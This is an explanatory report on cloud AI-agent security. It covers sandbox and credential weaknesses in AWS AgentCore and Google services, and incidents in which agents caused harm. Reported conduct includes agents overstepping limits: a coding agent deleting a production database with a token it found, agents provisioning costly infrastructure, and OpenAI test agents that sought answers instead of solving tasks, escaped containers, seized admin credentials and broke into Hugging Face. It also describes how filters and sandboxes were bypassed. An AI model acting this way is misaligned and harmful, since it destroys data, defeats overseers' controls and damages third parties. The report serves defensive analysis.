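*AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports tests of all three modes, run on 26 April. In sandbox mode, the interpreter could look up the names of AWS's own services but no others, and could connect only to S3. It also refused metadata requests without a session token. Gebala suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing public mode under an older name. By BeyondTrust's dates, AWS changed the sandbox between Unit 42's publication and Gebala's test, which is a simpler explanation for the different findings.

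VPC mode did worse than the sandbox at blocking lookups of outside names. Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but the interpreter could still look up outside names through AWS's standard resolver. Gebala then set AWS's DNS firewall to allow lookups of AWS names only. In the same test, lookups of outside names now failed, while lookups of AWS services still worked. AWS had pointed customers to this firewall, but anyone who moved to VPC mode without setting it up would have kept the weakness they were trying to avoid.

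Gebala looked up ordinary names and did not try to send data out. Gebala maintains a scanning tool for AWS accounts and offers consulting, but others can easily check the test, which took about six hours and cost eight cents.

S3 remains a possible way out of the sandbox. Gebala notes that hostile code might send data to an attacker's bucket if the interpreter's role can write to it, but did not test this. Older runtimes in VPC mode have a similar gap because, according to AWS, they keep an AWS-managed connection to S3 until the customer turns it off. AWS's compliance check for private networking, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks interpreters in public or sandbox mode as non-compliant.

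### The starter toolkit's roles

Unit 42's other AgentCore report concerns permissions. AWS's starter toolkit sets up a new agent with a memory store, a place for its container image and, unless the developer supplies one, an execution role. Unit 42 found that the automatically created role covered every agent's resources in the account as well as its own. An agent with this role could:

- read and alter other agents' memories
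- run code in any code interpreter
- start any other agent
- download any container image, including those of unrelated software

These permissions are more dangerous together. To read another agent's memory, an attacker also needs the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. But Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier inside. An attacker who did the same could read that agent's past conversations or plant false ones.

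Permission to run code in any interpreter matters for control-plane access because an interpreter can have its own role, so an agent with few permissions might run code under a much more powerful role. Whether the agent could reach a management API that way depends on the roles in the account. A reviewer would have to examine all those roles, because the agent's own policy would show only that it could use interpreters.

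AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Earlier, a September 2025 version of AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* had called the default deployment mode recommended and suitable for production. This referred to how the toolkit builds and hosts an agent, not to the agent's role, but a developer who followed the guide without supplying a role would have got the broad one.

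The security company Mitigant has since turned the finding into a repeatable test. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a hostile agent and a victim agent in one account, with the toolkit's role attached to the hostile one. Like Unit 42, Mitigant starts with an agent that is already hostile.

AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects. Its sample policy for AgentCore's managed harness, in *Security and access controls*, limits the harness to memory stores that share its name prefix and to AWS's built-in interpreters, which come without a customer's role. However, a developer who copies AWS's broader sample role for an ordinary runtime leaves open the route Unit 42 used to find the memory identifier.

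### Running code under another role

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, written after the service's preview in July 2025, points out that people and ordinary programs can use code interpreters too. An attacker with permission to start a session and submit code therefore doesn't need a hostile agent to do whatever the interpreter's role allows. In public mode, this included calling AWS's management APIs. In sandbox mode, most of those calls failed and only S3 worked.

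Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* then showed that sandbox mode did not solve the problem. Sonrai's code obtained the role's credentials from the metadata service inside the sandbox and returned them as ordinary program output. Sonrai used them from its own computer to call an AWS API that it could not reach from the sandbox. An AWS filter rejected submitted code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, but Sonrai easily got around it.

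A firewall alone may not keep an agent from gaining access to management APIs. A code interpreter has to return results, and those results can include credentials. If the credentials work outside the sandbox, they can still be used elsewhere when the sandbox's own connections are blocked. The role they belong to should therefore have no management permissions, even if the sandbox cannot reach a management API.

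AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It also published the credentials warning described earlier.

A similar problem affects the runtimes that host agents. According to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS added a way to run commands directly in a live runtime in March 2026, so that routine jobs such as tests and software builds don't have to go through the model. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* showed that anyone with just the InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand permission could obtain the runtime's credentials. The commands run alongside the agent with administrator rights. The model never receives the commands, so its training and prompt guardrails can't stop them.

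The method works only on runtimes that identify callers by their AWS accounts, because those that require a signed token from another identity provider reject the commands. BeyondTrust also obtained credentials from AgentCore's code interpreter and web browser, even though the browser's metadata service required session tokens. Customers can create either tool without a role, which leaves no credentials to steal.

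A caller who can create AgentCore resources and assign roles to them can also start a new runtime under a stronger role. This is the path through "create a runtime" in the earlier graph. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes permission to run commands. AWS says the policy does not include permission to create roles, so someone with only that policy would have to find a suitable existing role.

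These attacks can be hard to investigate. BeyondTrust found that even when a customer has turned on data events, AWS's audit log shows who ran a command and where, but not the command itself. A runtime's own log does record commands. An interpreter records submitted code only if the customer sets this up, and browser sessions leave no record of what happened in them.

BeyondTrust and AWS both advise limiting who can run commands in an agent's runtime. AWS says that not everyone who can invoke an agent should have this permission, and BeyondTrust suggests denying it across the organisation, with exceptions for approved roles. AWS also warns that a caller who can change certain model settings on its managed harness may be able to send a signed request, including session credentials, to an address they choose. Companies that offer an agent on this harness to the public should remove those settings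 from incoming requests.

Sonrai had also complained that customers could not attach an access policy to an individual AgentCore resource. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now lists runtimes, gateways and memory stores as supported, but not code interpreters. To restrict access to interpreters, customers still have to limit each caller's permissions or use an organisation-wide deny policy.

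### The findings side by side

| Finding | Attacker's starting point | Identity borrowed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Engine's default account (Unit 42) | A hostile agent | Google's service agent | Permissions limited to the agent's task |
| Agent Engine updates (Shparaga and Hasson) | Permission to update an agent | Google's service agent | A check that the user is entitled to the agent's identity |
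| Ray terminal (Shparaga and Hasson) | A read-only role | Custom Code Service Agent | A limit on who can open the terminal |
| AgentCore metadata (Unit 42) | An SSRF flaw in an agent | The agent's execution role | Compulsory session tokens |
| Sandbox lookups (BeyondTrust, Unit 42) | Hostile code in an interpreter | The interpreter's role | A filter on name lookups |
| Starter toolkit (Unit 42) | A hostile agent | The toolkit's role, and through it other agents' and interpreters' roles | Permissions limited to the agent's own resources |
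| Interpreter access (Sonrai Security) | Permission to submit code | The interpreter's role | A check that the caller is entitled to the role |
| Runtime commands (BeyondTrust) | Permission to run commands | The runtime's execution role | A check that the caller is entitled to the role |

In several of these cases, the cloud checked whether the caller could use a service but not whether the caller was entitled to use the identity that the service ran under. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a caller with few permissions acts through a service that has more. AWS leaves it to the customer to prevent this by limiting the permissions of the agent's role.

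The researchers showed how an attacker could get an identity's credentials, but none showed a runtime changing its own permissions, network rules or logs. Whether the credentials give access to the control plane depends on the identity. The Ray test came closest, with an account that had permission to issue tokens for other accounts, but the scopes of its token kept it from doing so.

### How much weight the tests can bear

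A real attacker would first have to get hostile code or instructions into an agent, or take over an account with the right permissions. The researchers suggest several ways this could happen. For example, BeyondTrust counts more than 270 outside software packages in AgentCore's interpreter, any of which could introduce hostile code if someone tampered with it. But the tests don't measure how often attackers succeed, so a company can't use them to estimate its risk of such an attack.

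The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Palo Alto Networks ends its reports by describing products that protect against the problems it found, and gives the toolkit's role the dramatic name "Agent God Mode". Security companies are more likely to publish a test that finds a problem than one that doesn't. The table therefore cannot be used to rank cloud providers, and Microsoft's absence from it is not evidence that its platform is safer.

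There are still good reasons to trust the technical findings. AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first result within three days. Unit 42 and BeyondTrust found the sandbox weakness separately, and two teams reached the same default identity at Google. The researchers also reported failed attempts, and none of them describes breaking out of AgentCore's virtual machines or reading another customer's data. BeyondTrust praises the strength of AWS's isolation.

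### Defects or documented behaviour?

Google and AWS mostly accepted the facts the researchers reported but disagreed about what they meant. AWS argues that customers choose an agent's role and decide who can use the agent, so they are responsible if they grant too much access. This argument has some merit, since programs on ordinary cloud machines can also obtain the machine's credentials, and an agent needs some access to read the files it works on.

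The researchers can reply that much of the documentation came after their reports. AWS promised complete isolation until BeyondTrust and Unit 42 showed otherwise, and added the warning about the toolkit's roles after hearing from Unit 42. Google also clarified its documentation in response to a report. Unit 42 adds that the security implications of documented behaviour may not be obvious.

AWS's actions are also hard to reconcile with its claim that everything worked as expected. It had built a filter to block metadata requests, but told Sonrai that it was normal for such requests to succeed. It gave the sandbox weakness a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card, although it had already decided not to fix the weakness. AWS fixed it a month after BeyondTrust disclosed it publicly.

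The sandbox lookups were a defect, because they contradicted what AWS had told customers. The missing session tokens were an unsafe default that AWS had known how to avoid since 2019. The toolkit's roles and Google's service agent acted within their permissions, but those permissions were too broad for a default that many developers would never examine. Access to a role's credentials from inside an AgentCore machine is part of the design, so customers should not expect a fix.

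Gebala notes that the sandbox weakness never received a CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track software flaws, because it counted as documented behaviour. CVE alerts would therefore not have warned customers that their isolated interpreters could send data out.

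## Incident reports: agents that held management credentials

Unlike the security tests, which began with hostile code or a hostile user, three incidents that became public in 2026 involved agents doing ordinary work. Someone had given the agents management credentials or left the credentials where the agents could read them.

### PocketOS and the token for domain names

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

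In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The agent then deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

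The founder and Railway both say that Railway issued the token, though some retellings name another provider. Crane had created it to add and remove domain names. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token was stored on the user's machine and had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. Such a token works on everything in the account, across every workspace the user belongs to.

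Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also had tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a customer could restrict a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

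Each is partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but Abdelwahab mentions none that restricts what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing production's domain names could apparently still have deleted production's storage. Outside apps that log in through Railway can have more detailed permissions.

They also disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data from "disaster backups" it kept at another site. Both sides had confirmed the recovery by 30 April (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

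Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same delay. It also delays deleting a volume's backups and says it will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. The delay gives customers time to notice a mistake, but an account-wide token can still request the same deletion.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's hosted tool server instead of stored tokens. The server's tokens are short-lived, and the user chooses which projects they cover. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still misuse one of them, and an agent that can run commands can bypass the server if it finds a token on disk. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in saying that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

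The undo period doesn't cover the data plane. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted production data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS got. A reply explained that Railway has safeguards for deleted volumes, and that a deletion inside the database is a very different case.

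Crane's post attracted attention largely because of the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands and did not mention cloud storage. Whatever the agent's reasons, Crane is right that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is "advisory, not enforcing".

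### The scan of DN42

On 9 May 2026, an AI agent sent a request to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise internet routing. It planned to index the network and wrote that it had to finish the following week, when its AWS key would expire. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent also wrote that its instructions did not allow it to write code in Git repositories. Its operator had apparently set that restriction but, according to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026), had given it full access to AWS.

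The agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It started five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its infrastructure template several times, duplicating the whole setup. The operator found out roughly a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

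DN42's members may have encouraged some of the spending. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress traffic is data leaving AWS, which the customer pays for). But the members had no access to the AWS account and could only talk to the agent.

InfoQ recommends running each agent in its own AWS account and using an organisation-wide policy to deny expensive types of machine. AWS would then have refused the request for those five machines. The agent could still have started many small ones, so the operator would also have needed to limit their number. InfoQ also recommends short-lived credentials, but they must expire very quickly to prevent this kind of harm. The operator's key was due to expire within about a week, and the agent ran up the bill in a day.

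### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal the same day the story spread, and GeekWire compared the two accounts.

| | The Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error", a misconfigured role |
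| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Effect | Interrupted an AWS system | Affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. No customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | AI tools had contributed to a second outage | The second event was elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |

The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper had already included Amazon's explanation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, Kiro's work did not go through the approval that a person's work normally would.

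Amazon argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same outage with any developer tool, or with none. It is right about the permission, but it then made peer review compulsory for production access, which suggests that one engineer's tool had been able to make the change without a second person's approval.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document about later incidents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and blamed systems that let a user's error spread too far. Amazon sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot determine how much Kiro's own choices contributed.

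### The permission and the missing control

| Case | Permission that made the harm possible | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An account-wide token that could delete production storage | A token limited to staging, with no production token on the developer's machine |
| DN42 scan | Full AWS access, including starting machines of any size | A deny on large machines and a limit on the number of small ones |
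| Kiro outage | A role that could delete a production environment | A narrower role, or compulsory review by a second person |

In all three cases the agent used a valid credential, and the cloud's access policies allowed what it did. As far as the reports show, none of the agents changed their own permissions, network rules or logs. The separation condition could therefore have been met in every case without preventing the harm.

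### Drama and missing denominators

People publish incidents that are dramatic or funny, and have no reason to write about an agent that deletes the right volume on request. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, according to Leib. Lan Tian filed the DN42 story under "Fun", and some readers wondered whether the anonymous operator had staged it.

Most of these accounts also come from one side. Crane wrote the original post roughly 30 hours after the deletion, while angry and with customers in difficulty, and reported the loss of data that Railway later recovered. Many people who read it will never have seen the correction. Railway used its own account of the incident to promote its safer products.

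These reports can show that an agent was able to cause damage with the credentials it held. Both parties in the PocketOS incident confirm what the token could access and that the deletion was immediate, and one confirmed case is enough to justify removing that access. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the times agents used similar credentials without trouble. They also can't show whether an agent is more dangerous than a person or a script with the same permissions.

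### Agents built to operate infrastructure

Some agents exist to repair infrastructure, so their owners can't take away all their management permissions. The separation condition protects only the agent's own runtime, so these agents also need limits on what they can change elsewhere, or one of them could do what the PocketOS agent did.

AWS and Microsoft sell such agents. Their 2026 documentation describes several layers of control, and the two differ most in how the agent gets permission to make a change.

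### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS DevOps Agent investigates outages by reading logs, metrics and settings. A customer sets up an "Agent Space", which defines the accounts and resources the agent can access. AWS runs the agent on its own infrastructure. The agent uses a separate role in each customer account it investigates, and AWS recommends making these roles read-only. The trust policy on the investigation role accepts requests only from agent spaces in the customer's own account, which AWS describes as protection against confused deputies. For Kubernetes, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes view-only access that customers can restrict to particular namespaces.

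The agent reads logs and resource tags that other people can write, so an attacker could hide instructions there. Until August 2026, AWS mainly guarded against this by limiting the agent's built-in tools, which could open tickets and support cases but could not change any resources. Customers could add their own tools, which AWS advised them to keep read-only. The agent also keeps a journal of its actions, which it cannot edit afterwards.

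Read-only permissions can widen over time. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, compared versions of AWS's ready-made read policy and found that AWS had added permissions in two updates within a week and removed none. A customer who attaches that policy accepts future additions without reviewing them.

On 25 August 2026, AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, explains the design and tests it. Changes are off by default. A customer has to register a second role, the "action role", and then enable the feature. After that, each change works as follows:

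1. The agent proposes an operation, such as adding a network route.
2. A person approves or rejects it.
3. If the person approves, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only that operation and those resources.
4. The agent carries out the operation with those credentials.

The action role's permissions only set an upper limit on what the agent can do. AWS's ready-made policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, is for "operator-approved mutations" and allows almost everything except managing identities, credentials and accounts. However, the session policy that narrows these permissions can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's first test, the agent tried to restore a missing firewall rule. The role's policy allowed this, but the attempt failed because the operation was not on AWS's list. In the second test, Takayama approved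 a new network route, and the agent added it and restored the connection.

The agent also refuses three kinds of operation even if the role allows them and a person approves:

- **Deleting resources.** AWS says people should do this with their own credentials.
- **Changing permission boundaries.** These limit the agent, so AWS does not let the agent alter them.
- **Assigning a role to a new machine or function.** The agent could otherwise gain that role's permissions indirectly.

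The last two refusals block the path in the earlier graph from "create a runtime" to a stronger role. The ready-made policy backs them up, because it grants no permission to change boundaries or assign roles. It does allow deletion, so the customer relies on AWS's refusal alone unless they write a narrower policy. The policy also allows changes to logging services, and a customer who wants to be sure that the agent cannot switch off logs should deny those changes separately.

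AWS has continued to adjust the feature. In October 2026, it announced in *What's new* a template that creates the action role with a trust policy that includes conditions to guard against confused-deputy attacks.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent has its own managed identity and starts at the Reader level, which is read-only. According to Microsoft, a customer can raise it to Privileged, which lets it carry out approved actions directly, such as restarting containers.

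When a Reader-level agent needs to change something, it asks to borrow a person's permissions. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve the request. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example in which the agent drafts a fix for a configuration problem but has to wait for a manager with that role to approve it.

Microsoft says that in a deep investigation, an SRE Agent reuses the Administrator's token for every operation in the task, then returns to its own identity. During the task, an instruction hidden in a log might lead the agent to use the Administrator's permissions for something the Administrator never considered. Customers can limit this risk by having approvals come from an account with only the permissions that repairs require. On AWS, by contrast, an approval produces credentials for one operation.

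Customers can also choose how much the agent does without asking. Microsoft describes a Review mode, in which each action waits for explicit approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which pre-approved sub-agents act automatically. In Autonomous mode, the permissions of the agent's identity are the main remaining limit.

The agent can also work in other companies' clouds. Its connections to Google Cloud start with read access. Microsoft says that selecting write access in the agent's settings does not add any permissions in Google Cloud, where an administrator has to grant them separately.

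### Changes through a reviewed pipeline

An agent can also help run infrastructure without holding a credential that can change it. The agent edits infrastructure-as-code files, a person reviews the edits, and a deployment program with its own identity applies them. Similarly, Railway's built-in agent can open pull requests, which propose code changes for someone to review, and Railway holds back the agent's destructive operations until a user has reviewed them.

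The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's review steps by calling the API directly. A deployment pipeline protects infrastructure only if the agent has no other way to change it, so the operator has to keep deployment credentials out of every file and machine the agent can access. The agent must also be unable to approve its own edits or change the approval rules.

AI can do part of the reviewing. In June 2026, AWS added a preview feature to DevOps Agent that checks code changes against a company's standards and tests them before release (AWS, 2026). This may catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss. But text hidden in a proposed change could influence a model that reads it, so an AI review should not be the final approval for changes to an agent's own limits.

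### Controls that hold and controls that only delay

| Control | Does it preserve the separation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Yes | The agent may read a stored credential that allows changes |
| Separate identity and account | Yes | Someone may later grant access between the accounts |
| Refusals that approval cannot override | Yes, for the operations they cover | The customer depends on the provider's list |
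| Reviewed pipeline | Yes, if it is the only route | A stray credential bypasses it |
| Human approval alone | No | People approve out of habit |
| Budget alert | No | It arrives after the spending |
| Delay before deletion | No | Someone has to notice in time |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | No, but they allow recovery | Recent work may be missing |

Human approval is weak protection by itself because the credential can still do the damage if the person approves. Claude Code's users approved nearly every prompt, and a person asked to approve a new network route at three in the morning may not work out where it leads. AWS's design is stronger because a hasty approval allows only one operation and can never allow a change to the agent's own boundary.

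InfoQ explains that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours, so an automatic response may start only after the money has been spent. The audit log records a machine launch within minutes, so an alert on launches would have reached the DN42 operator much sooner than the charge on their card. A rule denying launches of large machines would have prevented those launches altogether.

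Even a policy that blocks the creation of machines does not cover every expensive operation. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 for a single day after thieves stole its access keys and used them to call AI models. Calling a model is a data-plane operation that requires no new machine. The agency's application needed only one inexpensive model, but its keys worked with all of them, so restricting the keys to that model would have limited the loss.

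When other controls fail, backups help only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. A customer can copy backups to a separate account whose policies let the production account add copies but not remove them. PocketOS had not done this. It got its data back because Railway had kept copies that survived the deletion made with the token. Crane did not know about those copies when the rental companies opened on Saturday morning.

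## Incident reports: agents that reached the management of their own infrastructure

The PocketOS, DN42 and Kiro agents used management permissions that someone had given them or left in a file. Agents have also reached management APIs that their operators meant to keep from them. OpenAI has reported two such cases, a harmless one in 2024 and one in July 2026 that led to a break-in at another company.

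### An open container manager

The 2024 case comes from OpenAI's system card, a kind of safety report, for its o1 models (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had given one of them, o1-preview, a hacking challenge in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program should have been running in a container on the test network, but a bug had stopped the container from starting.

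While searching the network for its target, the model found the management API of Docker, the software that ran the containers. A configuration mistake had left this API open. The model used it to list the host machine's containers and briefly tried to repair the broken one. It then started a new copy of that container that printed the hidden text to the logs, and read the logs through the same API.

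Using an open management API takes little skill. The model didn't have to exploit a flaw in Docker, and it was not a strong hacker. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low, and the model solved fewer than one in ten professional-level challenges with 12 attempts at each.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and said it expects models to do this kind of troubleshooting. The test system stayed secure despite the mistake because its security did not depend on the container or the virtual machine. But OpenAI also saw elements of power-seeking, because when the task proved impossible, the model gained access to more resources and used them to reach its goal another way.

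### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The 2026 case also began with a security test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in containers with programming tools but no direct internet access. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of what followed.

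Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might store the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of its production systems. Agents in the same series of tests also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that its products use. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

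Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward.

The incident is poor evidence of how likely an agent that summarises a company's files is to break out, because such an agent works under very different conditions. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its ordinary product prompts greatly affect that likelihood. The incident is better evidence about infrastructure, because cloud permissions and network rules work the same way whether or not a model's safeguards are on. An attacker running their own model could also leave the safeguards off.

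### One package service for many agents

OpenAI gave the agents access to Artifactory so that they could install software packages without using the internet directly. Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own systems, fetched packages from outside and passed them on. Many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

OpenAI says agents used this credential to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, without exploiting any flaw. Each run had its own container, but agents in different runs could now share what they had found, including stolen credentials.

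On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. They could then create accounts on the service and run their own code there. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered the takeover only after the service failed on 4 July.

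OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route that the agents had used to become administrators. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. They could still send requests to Artifactory, which could still make connections that the agents could not.

This made Artifactory a confused deputy. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got Artifactory to make the connection instead. The firewall worked as intended, but it could not distinguish requests Artifactory made for an agent from its other requests.

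The shared service also kept material from one test to the next. Agents in earlier runs had left the means to forge administrator credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to become administrators, although OpenAI had not given them administrator rights.

A separate credential for each run would have made it easier to trace each agent's actions and to revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest, but it would not have fixed the flaws in Artifactory. To keep the runs apart, OpenAI would also have had to stop them from writing to storage that other runs could read.

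### From one worker to several clusters at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses programs called workers to process the datasets its users upload. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker reveal credentials. Later that day, agents found a way to run their own code on a worker, and they eventually ran it on 41 workers.

Elastic notes that an earlier attempt to reach the metadata service through the workers failed. That attempt used server-side request forgery, as the Capital One breach did, and Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses blocked it. Once agents could run code on the workers, they obtained the machines' temporary credentials from the metadata service.

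Different credentials from these workers gave very different amounts of access:

| What an agent held | What it could do with it |
|---|---|
| Temporary credentials of one worker's machine | Read details of that machine and its pod. Hugging Face's cluster refused requests for wider listings and for secrets |
| A worker's service-account token | Read a secret used by the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters |
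| The access tool's secret | Find about 54 Kubernetes destinations and view one cluster's inventory with rights equivalent to an administrator's |
| Secrets from the production clusters | Get into Hugging Face's private network, code repositories, messaging system and cloud accounts |

The agent in the first row used GPT-5.6 Sol. It had run code on a production worker and held a valid credential, but the credential covered only its own machine. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to go further and failed.

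The agent in the second row used the research model. It had got no further into the worker than the GPT-5.6 Sol agent had, but its token let it read a secret that gave access to other clusters. A program that processes datasets has no obvious need for that secret. If the token's permissions had been as narrow as those of the machine's credentials, the agent would have had to find another route.

It might well have found one. Another agent used Kubernetes functions for issuing tokens and managing machines to get into a more privileged program, and from there took full control of a worker's machine. The refusal in the first row shows that a narrow permission stopped one capable agent, but not that the cluster as a whole was safe.

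Early on 12 July, agents started a pod with full access to its host machine in one connected cluster, and another pod in a second cluster. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Access was read-only in the cluster whose inventory an agent could view, but elsewhere agents changed what was running.

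Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a shorter account of the same intrusion. The intruder gained control of individual machines, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company recorded more than 17,000 events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts them by day, with 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents began moving through the clusters and the network. Few human intruders could work at that pace, so the defenders had little time to notice a mistake in one role's permissions.

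### A change that nobody merged

On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to edit one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and open a draft pull request. This triggered an automated workflow, which ran code that contacted external systems. Hugging Face never merged or deployed the change.

A reviewed pipeline is one of the safer ways to let an agent change infrastructure, but here the workflow ran the agents' code before anyone had approved it. Companies often test proposed changes automatically so reviewers can see the results. The machine that runs those tests therefore needs the same limits as any other sandbox.

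The agents seem to have been looking only for the answers to their tests. According to Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It still took over machines and credentials that had nothing to do with the answers.

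### OpenAI's own control plane

The agents' activity in OpenAI's infrastructure played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it came closer to the limits on the agents themselves. On 9 July, one agent made Artifactory store a container image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted image. Any test container that OpenAI then started from that name would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

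Ten days later, agents escaped from a container running Artifactory and gained full control of the host machine. They then became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud-hosted secrets service, its identity service and the system that builds its software.

With these credentials, the agents created public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to machines behind them. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure. Creating a load balancer is a routine control-plane operation, but here it opened a path through the boundary meant to keep the agents off the internet.

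Unlike the agents in the earlier tests and incidents, the agents at OpenAI took actions that the separation condition exists to rule out. They changed the network around the research environment and started a pod with fewer restrictions than their own sandboxes.

A search of the agents' permissions would probably have missed the path, because those permissions allowed little more than running code and fetching packages. The path depended on previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and a recently published flaw in Linux. An operator can partly allow for such flaws by assuming that an agent will take over any service it can contact, and repeating the search with that service's permissions. If the search reaches the control plane, the service needs narrower permissions, or the agent shouldn't be able to contact it.

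### The alert on 19 July

Artifactory had cloud roles of its own. OpenAI's investigation began when a monitoring tool noticed that these roles were making unusual calls to identity APIs. OpenAI's list of key events for that day gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal tokens for the build system and use cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
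| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine under Artifactory |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod in the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a challenge they were meant to solve |
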